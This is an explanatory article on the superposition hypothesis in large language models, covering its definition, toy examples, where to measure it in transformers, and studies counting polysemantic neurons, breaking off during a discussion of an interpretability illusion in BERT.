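# Evidence of superposition in large language models

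## What superposition claims and what would count as evidence

Superposition is the hypothesis that a neural network represents more features of its input than it has dimensions. Each feature has its own direction in the network's internal space. Because there are more directions than dimensions, they cannot all be at right angles, and some of them interfere with one another. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain neural networks by their internal computations, adopted the idea to explain why many individual units of a network respond to several unrelated things. According to *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a paper on extracting features from the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, the idea had appeared earlier in studies of word embeddings (vectors that stand for words). In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) then trained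 very small networks and showed that they use superposition. That result doesn't settle whether large language models do the same, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class as a hypothesis in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field.

### Activations, neurons and features

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. For every token, each layer computes a long list of numbers called activations. A list of 4,000 numbers can be treated as an arrow from the origin to a point in a 4,000-dimensional space, and most of the argument about superposition concerns the geometry of these arrows.

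Some of the numbers belong to MLP neurons, the units of the feed-forward (MLP) part of a layer. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a nonlinear function such as the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The model also keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to.

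A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is French", but this definition doesn't settle how to count features. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and found fault with all of them. If any function of the input is a feature, then an arbitrary blend of "cat" and "car" is as good a feature as "cat". If a feature has to be a concept that people understand, the definition excludes anything a protein-folding model might discover before biologists do. They loosely settled on the third definition, that features are properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admitted that it is slightly circular. Barez and colleagues add a causal requirement that a feature's activation must both predict the presence of the concept and affect what the model does. Any claim that features outnumber dimensions depends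 on which definition is used to count them.

A feature direction is the vector along which a network represents a feature. The best-known illustration comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" lands near the vector for "queen", as if royalty and gender each had their own direction. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks generally work this way. It allows a network to use many layers of nonlinear computation to establish that a text is French, as long as the network then records the result by adding a multiple of one fixed vector. Linear classifiers can read many concepts out of activations, which supports the hypothesis. Barez and colleagues also list exceptions, including algorithmic representations that rely on nonlinear transformations, and treat the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in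 some settings. Superposition, as described below, assumes that the hypothesis holds for the features in question.

### Why language makes the idea plausible

A model predicts text better if it can recognise an enormous number of things, such as people, places, programming languages, the tone of a letter, or an unclosed bracket. Nearly all of them are absent at any given point in the text. Elhage and colleagues point out that most tokens do not refer to Martin Luther King or belong to a clause describing music. Researchers describe features that are rarely active as sparse. A network that gave each of these features its own dimension would leave almost all its dimensions unused almost all the time.

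A space of n dimensions holds only n directions at exact right angles, but the number it can hold at nearly right angles grows exponentially with n. With more than n directions, some overlap is unavoidable, and mathematicians know the least amount possible. Research on compressed sensing shows that one can often reconstruct a long list of numbers from a much shorter list of measurements, as long as most of the numbers are zero.

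Neither fact shows that training would produce such an arrangement. Elhage and colleagues tested this by training tiny networks to compress five artificial features, of unequal importance, into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. In related runs with 20 features and five dimensions, a network without the final ReLU kept only the five most important features, however sparse the data.

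These experiments show that ordinary training can produce superposition. But the experimenters built their synthetic data to be sparse and to contain more features than the model has dimensions, so the results don't show whether language has these properties. Elhage and colleagues write that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

### The definition

Write f₁, f₂ and so on for the values of the features at some token, most of them zero, and w₁, w₂ and so on for their directions. With d features, and an activation vector h that has m numbers in it, linear representation means

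h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d,

or h = Σ fᵢwᵢ for short. To read feature 1 back out, one takes the dot product of h with some readout direction v₁, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The dot product of two directions at right angles is zero. Putting the sum for h into the readout gives

v₁·h = (v₁·w₁)f₁ + (v₁·w₂)f₂ + … + (v₁·w_d)f_d.

The term with f₁ is the signal. The remaining terms are interference, the error that other active features cause because their directions overlap with the readout direction. Suppose the readout direction is w₁, with length 1, and w₁·w₂ = 0.1. If feature 1 is absent and feature 2 has the value 5, the readout gives 0.5, as though feature 1 were faintly present. A threshold can remove one such error. But if fifty other features are active at value 1, each overlapping by 0.1 with random sign, their errors typically add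 up to about 0.7, which a threshold can't reliably separate from a real signal of 1. Sparsity limits this interference because few features are active at once.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, turn this into a definition with two conditions, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory and practice, also adopt. A set of features is in superposition if:

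1. **Interference.** Each feature's direction has a nonzero dot product with the direction of at least one other feature in the set.
2. **Recoverability.** A single decoder, meaning one fixed function from h to the feature values, recovers every feature in the set to within a stated tolerance.

R² measures how well a feature is recovered. It equals 1 minus the average squared error divided by the variance of the feature, so a perfect readout scores 1 and a readout that always guesses the feature's average scores 0. The decoder has to be the same for all inputs and all features in the set, because a decoder that changed between inputs could itself supply the answer.

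Neither condition requires more features than dimensions. Two directions in a plane, 60 degrees apart, overlap, and inverting a two-by-two matrix recovers both features exactly, so both conditions hold with only two features in two dimensions. Elhage and colleagues exclude this case by using the term superposition only when the matrix of dot products between feature directions has no inverse, which must happen once nonzero directions outnumber dimensions. The full claim therefore requires both conditions and more recoverable features than dimensions. Shi and colleagues call the ratio of recoverable features to dimensions the packing degree, which cannot exceed 1 when the feature directions are at right angles.

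### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case that meets all of this fits on a single number line, and Shi and colleagues work it out in full. Features A and B are each either present (1) or absent (0), independently, with the same small probability p. The network has one dimension, and stores A in the positive direction and B in the negative direction, so that h = A − B. The ReLU decoder reads A as h when h is positive and as zero otherwise, and reads B in the same way from −h. For p = 0.01, the possibilities are these:

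| Features present | How often | h | A according to the ReLU decoder | A according to the best linear decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 98.01% | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| A only | 0.99% | 1 | 1 | 0.51 |
| B only | 0.99% | −1 | 0 | −0.49 |
| both | 0.01% | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

The ReLU decoder fails only when both features are present, because they cancel and leave the network in the same state as if neither were. This happens with probability p², and each feature has variance p(1 − p), so R² = 1 − p/(1 − p). R² is about 0.99 at p = 0.01, 0.75 at p = 0.2 and zero at p = 0.5, so the scheme depends on the features being rare.

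A linear decoder can only scale and shift h. Half of the variance of h comes from A and half from B, and scaling and shifting can't separate them, so the best linear decoder has an R² of exactly one half for every p. The last column of the table shows that when B is present, the linear reading of A is −0.49, about as far below zero as the reading is above zero when A is present. Prieto and colleagues call this situation non-linear superposition, because some decoder meets the tolerance but no linear decoder does. A researcher who looked for feature A with a linear classifier would get a mediocre score and might conclude that the network hardly represents it.

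Sharing a dimension between A and B is worthwhile only if it gives a lower error than using the whole dimension for A and dropping B. If the decoder reads B as zero, dropping it gives a total squared error of p, or 0.01 here, compared with 2p², or 0.0002, for sharing. A fairer comparison uses a decoder that guesses B's average, which lowers the error to p(1 − p). Sharing still has the lower error whenever p is below one third. Three features can also share a plane. Three directions 120 degrees apart have dot products of −½ with each other, so when one feature is active at value 1, the three readouts are 1, −½ and −½, and a ReLU removes the two errors exactly. If all three features are equally active, the vectors sum to zero and no decoder can recover the features.

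Unlike A and B, real features are not independent. Prieto and colleagues trained small autoencoders, networks that rebuild their input after passing it through a narrow middle layer, on which of the 10,000 most frequent words appeared in chunks of text. Words that often occur together ended up with related directions. For example, "December" and "Christmas" overlap, and since a text with one often has the other, the interference from "December" helps to rebuild "Christmas". The networks relied on this more when the middle layer was narrow or when training penalized large weights. Overlapping directions can therefore also be a sign of superposition, as well-separated ones can, and the overlap need not be harmful.

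The result also shows a weakness in the definition. If a dataset's d features are so strongly correlated that they vary in only m independent ways, a linear decoder can recover all d features from m numbers without error. Prieto and colleagues count this as linear superposition. A sceptic can fairly reply that the network has compressed nothing, because the data varied in only m independent ways to begin with. A count of recovered features is therefore stronger evidence of superposition when the features vary independently.

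### Mixed neurons without superposition

Most people first encounter superposition through polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features. Superposition predicts such neurons because if features outnumber neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one feature. But polysemantic neurons can also occur without superposition, as an example with two features and two neurons shows.

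Suppose feature A activates only neuron 1, with direction (1, 0), and feature B activates only neuron 2, with direction (0, 1). Rotating both directions by 45 degrees turns A into (0.71, 0.71) and B into (−0.71, 0.71). Feature A now raises both neurons, and feature B lowers the first and raises the second, so both neurons are polysemantic. Yet the dot product of the two directions is still −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, and rotating back recovers both features perfectly. The first condition fails, so there is no superposition, and the same would be true of 4,000 features rotated in 4,000 dimensions. Whether neurons look mixed depends on which axes one inspects, but the dot products between feature directions do not. In an MLP layer, the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which somewhat favors features that line up with neurons (such axes form a privileged basis). Mixing is therefore more surprising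 there than in the residual stream, but it is still not conclusive evidence of superposition.

Neurons can also become polysemantic by accident during training. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al.) shows with theory and small experiments that this happens even when there are more than enough neurons for every feature. Because a network's weights start out random, one neuron may happen to respond slightly more than any other to two unrelated features, and training then strengthens both connections. If each of 1,000 features starts out best matched to a random one of 4,000 neurons, any two features have a 1/4,000 chance of sharing a neuron, so about 125 pairs will share one at the start. Some of these pairs may separate during training. Comparing the number of features with the number of dimensions can rule this explanation out, but measuring overlap cannot, because features that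 share a neuron by accident also have overlapping directions.

Composition is harder to exclude, because it can pass every test so far. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) explains it with an example of four colours and four shapes. One network might have a neuron for each of the sixteen combinations. Another might have eight neurons, one per colour and one per shape, and represent a red circle by activating "red" and "circle". The second network's features are the colours and shapes, which don't overlap. But if a researcher decides in advance that the features are combinations such as "red circle" and "red square", there are sixteen features in eight dimensions. Their directions overlap, since red circles and red squares share the "red" neuron. One fixed decoder can still recover them all. For "red circle", it adds the "red" and "circle" neurons, subtracts 1, and applies a ReLU. The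 recovery is perfect as long as only one object appears at a time. With a red circle and a blue square together, the decoder also reports a red square that is not there.

Composition and superposition differ in whether the network has simpler parts from which it builds the supposed features. Mistaking composition for superposition is a serious worry in language, because so many candidate features ("French legal text", "a question about chemistry") look like combinations. Olah argues that the two compete for the same space, so the more freely features combine, the fewer of them a network can pack in beyond its number of dimensions. Testing the candidate parts separately from the whole can sometimes distinguish the two cases, and researchers have tried this in probing experiments on language models.

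Some neurons that appear to mix unrelated concepts may not. A neuron that responds to both river banks and savings banks may simply respond to the word "bank". *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that earlier work on polysemantic neurons did not check for shared word forms. Barez and colleagues allow for concepts that people have no name for, and a neuron that consistently follows one of those will also appear to mix unrelated concepts.

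### Five claims of increasing strength

"The model uses superposition" bundles together several statements that need different evidence. In rough order of strength they are:

| Claim | What would support it | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| A neuron is mixed | It responds strongly to features that have nothing in common | Rotation, accident in training, a shared word form |
| A feature is spread over neurons | Several neurons together detect it much better than the best single one | Rotation |
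| Feature directions overlap | Directions estimated for different features have dot products clearly different from zero | Accident in training, composition, errors in the estimates |
| One decoder recovers more features than there are dimensions | More than m features reach a stated R² on text that played no part in fitting the decoder | Composition, features that vary together |
| The network uses them | Changing the activations along a feature's direction changes the model's output as the feature's meaning predicts, for more features than dimensions | Edits that disturb other features through the same overlap |

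The claims do not each follow from the one before. In the one-dimensional example, the directions of A and B overlap completely, but neither feature is spread over several neurons. The last two claims distinguish superposition from competing explanations, but they also take the most work to test. The first two take little work to test, but a model could satisfy both with no more features than dimensions.

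All five share a difficulty. In a toy model, the directions w₁, w₂ and so on are parameters that the experimenter can read directly. In a trained language model, neither the features nor their directions are known in advance. A researcher has to guess a feature and look for its direction, or fit a large set of directions to the activations and hope that they correspond to something. Either procedure can recover feature values well and still get the directions wrong, so Shi and colleagues, who grade claims about individual features on their own six-level scale, distinguish the two. They also separate both from causal use. A trained decoder may extract information that no later layer reads, and a later layer may use a feature without reconstructing its value to the tolerance that the definition requires. Evidence that the network uses a feature has to come from intervening on it.

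## Choosing where to measure: the residual stream or the MLP neurons

To compare the number of features with the number of dimensions, a researcher has to choose which activations to measure. A transformer produces several lists of activations for every token, and features could outnumber dimensions in more than one of them. The two main candidates are the residual stream and the MLP neurons. In GPT-2 small, the residual stream has 768 dimensions and each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons. A transformer stores features in the residual stream and computes new ones with the neurons, so the two places need different tests.

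### One layer, step by step

GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a vector of 768 numbers for each of them. At each position in a text, the residual stream starts out as the vector of the token there, plus a vector for the position itself. Twelve layers then add to it in turn. In each layer, 12 attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and then the MLP layer works on every token separately:

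1. Each of the 3,072 neurons takes a weighted sum of the 768 numbers in the stream, after a normalisation step, and adds a constant.
2. A nonlinear function acts on each of these sums separately. GPT-2 uses the GELU, a smoothed version of the ReLU.
3. Each neuron has an output vector of 768 numbers. The layer multiplies this vector by the neuron's activation and adds the result to the stream.

In slightly simplified notation, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, a study of the Pythia family of open language models, write these steps as

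h′ = h + W_out σ(W_in γ(h) + b_in) + b_out,

where h is the stream before the MLP layer and h′ the stream after it. The function γ is the normalisation, σ is the nonlinear function, W_in and W_out hold the neurons' input and output weights, and the b terms are constants. After the last layer, another matrix turns the stream into a score for each of the 50,257 possible next tokens.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a layer only adds to the residual stream. A feature that layer 2 writes for layer 9 to use therefore shares the stream's 768 dimensions with everything the layers in between write. Holding more than 768 features in the stream this way is bottleneck superposition. The same paper notes that each attention or MLP layer uses only a narrow part of the stream, so the features one layer handles may have far fewer than 768 dimensions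 to share.

The MLP layer instead computes new features, such as "these two tokens form the name of a city". If it computes more than 3,072 of them, that is neuron superposition. This should be measured after the nonlinearity (step 2), because the 3,072 sums before it all come from the same 768 numbers and can vary in at most 768 independent ways. Only the nonlinearity removes this limit. Gurnee and colleagues also measured there because the rest of the network receives linear combinations of the values after the nonlinearity.

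### Why single neurons can be informative

Suppose someone applied the same rotation to every vector that enters a trained model's residual stream and to all the weights that read from the stream. The model would make the same predictions, but each of the 768 coordinates would hold a different mixture of features. Training therefore has almost no reason to line features up with individual coordinates, although the symmetry is not exact, because the normalisation step and the training algorithm treat the coordinates individually to some degree.

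Unlike the residual stream, MLP neurons can't be rotated without changing what the network computes. Suppose a layer has two neurons whose weighted sums are (1, −1). A ReLU turns these into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The neurons' own axes therefore matter, and they form a privileged basis. Two features that share a neuron also share its nonlinearity and can interfere with each other there, so a network with enough neurons has some reason to represent features with separate neurons. That reason is weak for features that almost never occur together.

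Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the neuron axes matter in practice. They took 21 compound words, such as "social security", and measured how well a single neuron's activation separated each compound from other pairs containing one of its words. They then repeated the test on random directions, made by multiplying the neuron activations by a random matrix, and averaged the results over five such matrices. The 50 best neurons outperformed the 50 best random directions. They think the test understates the difference, because separating a compound from pairs that share one of its words is easier than separating it from all other text.

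Gurnee and colleagues note that earlier work had found mixed residual coordinates. Unlike mixed neurons, these don't need an explanation, so a test in the residual stream has to estimate feature directions instead of examining individual coordinates.

Looking at neurons one at a time can still give an incomplete answer. Gurnee and colleagues imagine 100 neurons that each respond to one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. The layer represents 200 features with 100 neurons, although no feature is spread over several neurons. The network can tell a neuron's two meanings apart because the residual stream already records whether the text is code or fiction. A decoder given only the 100 neurons couldn't do this, so under the recoverability condition, whether the layer shows superposition depends on which activations the decoder receives.

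### Counting tokens

The residual stream starts with token vectors, and one can prove that some of them overlap without running the model. GPT-2 small has 50,257 token vectors in 768 dimensions. At most 768 of them can be at right angles to one another, so any 769 include at least one overlapping pair. Shi and colleagues give the classical bound that, among d vectors of length 1 in m dimensions, some pair must have a dot product of at least √((d − m)/(m(d − 1))) in absolute value, which is 0.036 for GPT-2 small's vocabulary. Random directions in 768 dimensions typically overlap by about the same amount, so the vocabulary could fit without any special arrangement. How much the actual vectors overlap has to be measured.

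Overlap satisfies the interference condition. The recoverability condition is also easy to satisfy, because only one token occupies each position. If all the token vectors are different and have length 1, the current token's vector has a dot product of 1 with itself and less than 1 with every other, so a threshold just below 1 identifies it. This would work even in two dimensions, with 50,257 different points on a circle. Gurnee and colleagues describe a similar construction for features that exclude each other. The threshold is essential, because a purely linear decoder that had to output 1 for the current token and 0 for the others would reach an average R² of at most 1.5% if all tokens were equally common.

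If "the current token is *cat*" counts as a feature, then GPT-2 small's token vectors are in superposition, with about 65 features per dimension. Liu, Liu and Gore count this way when they treat tokens as the basic features of a model's output matrix. But a network can tell 50,257 tokens apart without a separate feature for each. Sixteen yes-or-no properties would be enough, since they allow 65,536 combinations. The directions of those properties could all be at right angles, and the token vectors would still overlap wherever two tokens shared a property. Real tokens do share properties, such as language, part of speech and capitalisation. The overlap could therefore come from composition, which the token count can't rule out.

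Gurnee and colleagues make a similar argument about neurons. They think GPT-3, which has about 5 million neurons, probably knows about more people than that. Most names consist of several tokens, and they argue that recognising so many sequences requires a nonlinearity. The argument makes neuron superposition plausible, but it relies on a guess about what the model knows. The model could also recognise some people through combinations of more general features.

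### Storing features

A stored feature is useful only if a later layer can pick it out of the residual stream. An MLP neuron does this with a weighted sum, so its input weights act as a readout direction. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) distinguish the claim that a layer stores features as a sum of directions from the claim that a linear readout can recover them. Researchers often treat these as one claim.

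One of their examples uses the features "cat" and "happy". As an illustration, suppose "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has the direction (0.6, 0.8), so their dot product is 0.6. The readout (1, −0.75) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", and the readout (0, 1.25) gives 0 for "cat" and 1 for "happy". Although the directions overlap, neither feature interferes with reading the other, because each readout is at right angles to the other feature's direction. With more features than dimensions, it isn't possible to read every feature without interference from the others.

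Garg and colleagues also calculate how many dimensions linear readout requires. Suppose that at most k of m features are active at once. A nonlinear decoder can recover all the features from a number of dimensions that grows like k log(m/k). Linear readouts with a small error on every such input need nearly k² log(m/k), and adding a constant and an activation function to each readout doesn't reduce this number much. Doubling k roughly doubles the dimensions the nonlinear decoder needs and roughly quadruples the dimensions the linear readouts need. In both cases m appears only inside a logarithm, so the total number of features matters much less than the number active at once.

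### Computing new features with shared neurons

Suppose a layer has to detect when two features are both present (a logical AND). If the features have values 0 and 1, one neuron can do this for one pair by computing ReLU(x + y − 1), like the earlier decoder for "red circle". Covering every pair of 100 features this way would take 4,950 neurons. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) defines a layer as computing in superposition if it has fewer neurons than the number of Boolean formulas (yes-or-no functions such as AND) it computes.

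Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, show how neurons can share the work of detecting pairs of features. They connect each neuron to a random subset of the features and subtract 1, so that it becomes active when at least two features in its subset are present. Suppose three neurons are connected to features A, B, C and D; to A, B, E and F; and to A, B, G and H. Each neuron helps detect six different pairs. When only A and B are present, all three neurons output 1, so their average is 1. When only C and D are present, the first outputs 1 and the others 0, so the average is one third. Adding more neurons that share A and B but differ in their other connections shrinks this false signal further.

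The proof applies when the number of active features is capped and the total number of features is very large. Shi and colleagues calculate that for a million features the leading term in the bound is about 25 billion neurons, which is fewer than the 500 billion pairs of features but far more than any real layer has. They also report the main result of *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, which shows that a network can store far more features than it can compute. The number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width m, but a network with a fixed number of layers and fixed precision can compute at most about m²/log m outputs if the same architecture has to handle every task in a broad family.

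### ANDs in a random network

Linearly readable ANDs can also appear without any training. Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide one-layer network with random weights makes the AND of every pair of its input features linearly readable. To see why, take features A and B, and divide the neurons into those whose weights for A and B have the same sign and those whose weights have opposite signs. Suppose the weights have a standard deviation of 1 and no other features are present. The average activations are then:

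| Features present | Same-sign neurons | Opposite-sign neurons | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only, or B only | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| both | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

When both features are present, weights of the same sign reinforce each other and weights of opposite sign partly cancel. Dividing the difference between the two averages by 0.47 therefore gives a linear readout of "A and B". The same neurons, grouped differently, provide a readout for every other pair.

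The readout errors shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of neurons. A random layer with 768 input features and 3,072 neurons has 294,528 pairs of features. If only one feature of a pair is present, the readout for that pair has a typical error of about 0.05. If ten unrelated features are active at once, a similar calculation gives about 0.4, even with the readouts rescaled for that case, so the result depends heavily on sparsity. The theorem also assumes that each feature is either present or absent and has its own input coordinate instead of being in superposition.

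This result weakens a natural test for neuron superposition, which is to train linear probes on a layer's neurons for thousands of combinations, such as "French and legal", and see whether most of them work. A layer with random weights could pass the same test, although training never taught it any of these combinations. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain why earlier work found that linear probes can read arbitrary XORs (exactly one of two features is present) from language models. They also warn that a sparse autoencoder may find features that the model never uses. Running the same probes on a layer with random weights would show how much of their success is due to training.

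### What trained networks do

There is much less evidence on whether trained language models compute in this way. Gurnee and colleagues found groups of neurons in early Pythia layers that jointly pick out compound words, which they believed was the first example of neuron superposition in a real language model. Other evidence is indirect. When a layer computes with imperfect readings of its inputs, the errors can grow from layer to layer, so Hänni and colleagues add layers that correct small errors in their theoretical network. If language models do something similar, small changes to their activations should have little effect on the output. Heimersheim and Mendel found this in GPT-2 small in 2023. Hänni and colleagues call this weak evidence, and a network could be insensitive to small changes for other reasons. More recent experiments by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggest that the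 correction is specific to features, according to *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026).

Even small networks don't always learn to compute with shared neurons. Shi and colleagues describe a dispute about networks with 50 neurons that had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. Braun and co-workers reported in 2025 that such a network did better than the obvious solution of handling 50 features perfectly and ignoring the rest. Bhagat and co-workers then found that this advantage came from an unintended linear mixing of the features in the task and disappeared when they removed the mixing.

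*Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) reports that the result depends on the training objective. Networks trained on the squared error still handled only half the features. Networks trained on the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more, learned all 100 about equally well. The standard deviation of the error across features, divided by its mean, was 0.999 for the squared error and between 0.028 and 0.046 for exponents between 2.5 and 8. This ratio is 1 when half the features have no error and the other half share it equally. In the network trained on the fourth power, each feature used 5 to 7 neurons. Language models are trained to maximise the probability of the next token, so it is unclear which result applies to them.

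### Attention heads

Researchers have studied attention heads less. Each head also compresses the residual stream into short vectors, with 64 numbers in GPT-2 small, where bottleneck superposition could occur. Heads may also exhibit attention superposition, in which several heads share one simple operation, such as copying a name from earlier in the text, and each head takes part in several operations.

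In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this by training a replacement for each attention layer of Pythia-160M. The original layer has 12 heads, while the replacement has about 6,000, each of which writes along a single direction. Only 64 of these are active per token. They then counted how many original heads it took to account for 90% of each new head's output. About half of the new heads needed one, a quarter needed two, and the remaining quarter needed three or more. These counts come from the paper's appendix and conflict with its main text, which says that only about 25% of the new heads are spread over several original heads. One new head, which predicts "you" when a phrase repeats, drew almost equally on two original heads.

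These results support the idea that operations are spread over heads. They don't show that a layer performs 6,000 operations, because the authors chose that number and several heads may do the same job.

*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) examines individual heads instead. A head's attention depends on a matrix that compares the streams at two positions. This matrix can be split into pairs of directions, one for each position. In Pythia heads that help choose the right name to complete a sentence, a few pairs account for most of the attention, and training generally made the split sparser. But the directions for each position are at right angles to each other by construction, and a head with 64 dimensions has at most 64 pairs. The method can therefore show that a head relies on few features at a time, but not that it handles more features than it has dimensions.

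The table lists the tests for each place, with dimensions for GPT-2 small.

| Site | What superposition would look like | Which test applies | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token vectors, 768 dimensions | A separate feature for each of the 50,257 tokens, with overlapping directions | Counting tokens and measuring dot products | Tokens may be combinations of fewer than 768 properties |
| Residual stream, 768 dimensions | More than 768 features that one decoder can recover | Estimating directions with probes or sparse autoencoders, then measuring overlap and editing activations | Mixed coordinates, which any rotation produces; composition |
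| MLP neurons, 3,072 per layer | More than 3,072 computed features, with neurons that serve several | Inspecting single neurons, comparing the best neuron with small groups, and repeating the test with random weights | Neurons shared by accident; combinations that are readable even in a random layer |
| Attention heads, 12 per layer | More operations than heads, with some spread over several heads | Training a sparse replacement and tracing its units back to the original heads | A number of units that the researcher chose; heads that duplicate each other |

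## Counting the neurons that respond to unrelated things

Because MLP neurons form a privileged basis, it makes sense to ask what a single neuron responds to. Since 2020, researchers have studied several hundred thousand neurons, first by hand and later with language models as annotators, and found simple, accurate descriptions for very few. How strongly this supports superposition depends on how they chose the input text and how they wrote and scored the descriptions.

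### From activations to a score

A careful version of the test has four steps:

1. Run the model on a large and varied corpus and record the neuron's activation at every token.
2. Select passages from the whole range of activations, from the strongest down to zero, and set some of them aside.
3. Have a person or a language model describe what activates the neuron, listing unrelated patterns separately.
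4. Have a second annotator, who sees only the description, predict the activations in the passages set aside, and compare the predictions with the real values.

The score is usually the correlation between predicted and real activations. Its square is roughly the share of variance the description accounts for, so a correlation of 0.7 corresponds to about half.

Many studies skip the second step and show the annotator only the passages with the highest activations, which can hide part of what a neuron does. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports that activations of Llama neurons for different concepts formed separate bell-shaped distributions with limited overlap. The top passages for such a neuron would show only the concept with the highest range.

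Gated MLP layers, which most recent open models use, create a further problem, because a gated neuron can respond to one kind of text with large positive activations and to another with large negative ones. A list of its highest activations would leave out the second kind. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, write the activation of a gated neuron as the product of two weighted sums, one of which first passes through a smooth relative of the ReLU. If the factor that passes through this function comes out as 1.8, the activation is 5.4 when the other sum is 3 and −5.4 when it is −3.

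### Patterns per neuron

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, counted by hand the patterns that individual neurons respond to. They took a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text and picked 10 neurons at random from each layer, 160 out of 65,536. For each neuron, they found the 25 sentence beginnings in the training set that activated it most. A graduate student in language processing then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25. Every neuron had at least one such pattern, and the average was 3.6. Neurons in the lower layers mostly responded to surface patterns such as a shared last word, while neurons in the upper layers responded more often to topics.

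The 25 examples are a tiny sample of each neuron's behaviour. On a typical input, between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons were active, so the average neuron was active on millions of sentence beginnings in a training set of about 100 million tokens. A neuron's patterns may also be related. The annotators described one neuron in layer 6 as responding to military text and to text ending in "base" or "bases". The sentences were about military bases, so both descriptions fit them.

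Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the work for all of the roughly 307,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. GPT-4 wrote a description of each neuron from its top passages, then used the description to predict the neuron's activations. The descriptions accounted for more than half of the variance in only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, just over 1,000 neurons had a correlation of 0.8 or more between predicted and actual activations. Short descriptions therefore rarely worked, but this doesn't show that the other 98% of neurons are polysemantic, because the study asked for one description per neuron and didn't count unrelated patterns.

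Later methods produce several descriptions for each neuron. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) examined neurons from an early, a middle and a late layer of GPT-2 XL and of Llama 3.1 8B. For each neuron, the method collects 1,000 passages from the top 1% of activations, divides them into five groups by similarity and uses a language model to describe each group. One GPT-2 XL neuron that earlier work had labelled "possibly monosemantic" was given descriptions about quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles. Because the number of groups is fixed, the method can show how much a neuron's descriptions differ but can't count its features.

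*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest counts, from three models with gated MLPs. GPT-4o drafted descriptions of each neuron from passages with high activations and split them into single conditions. A clustering algorithm then merged conditions with similar meanings, choosing the number of clusters itself. Depending on the layer, neurons averaged 4.5 to 5.5 concepts in Llama-3.1-8B, 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 2.3 to 2.4 in Qwen3-4B. The study examined the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers per model. Neurons that are active so often are the most likely to have several uses, so the averages may not hold for whole layers.

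Liu and colleagues' examples suggest that some of these concepts are the same thing described at different levels of detail. An earlier method had described neuron 12085 in layer 5 of Llama as responding to US cities, in text that often mentioned a university. Their method split this into three concepts: the token "Rolla" (a university town in Missouri), towns known for particular institutions, and names of towns anywhere in the world. Rolla belongs to all three. Llama also had the lowest description scores, with average correlations between 0.39 and 0.52, compared with 0.55 to 0.66 in the other two models. Its neurons may respond to more unrelated things, which would make them harder to describe, or their descriptions may be vaguer and so get split into more concepts.

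| Study | Neurons examined | Text the annotator saw | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geva and colleagues | 160 of 65,536 in a 16-layer model | 25 sentence beginnings with the highest activations | 3.6 patterns per neuron |
| Bills and colleagues | All 307,000 in GPT-2 XL | Passages with the highest activations | One description accounts for over half the variance in 1.7% of neurons |
| *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* | A selection from three layers each of GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.1 8B | 1,000 passages from the top 1% | Always five descriptions, which may or may not resemble each other |
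| Liu and colleagues | The 200 most often active in each of four layers, in three gated models | Passages with high activations | 2.2 to 5.5 concepts per neuron |

### Random directions also show patterns

People find patterns in top passages very easily. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed this with BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words. BERT's final layer computes 768 numbers for a marker at the start of each sentence, and the paper treated each coordinate as a neuron. Coordinate 221 seemed to have a clear but different meaning in each of three text collections. The sentences with the highest values were questions about the meaning of songs in a collection from the website Quora, descriptions of historical events that began with a date in Wikipedia, and descriptions of characters handling objects such as a briefcase and a business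 card in a collection of novels.

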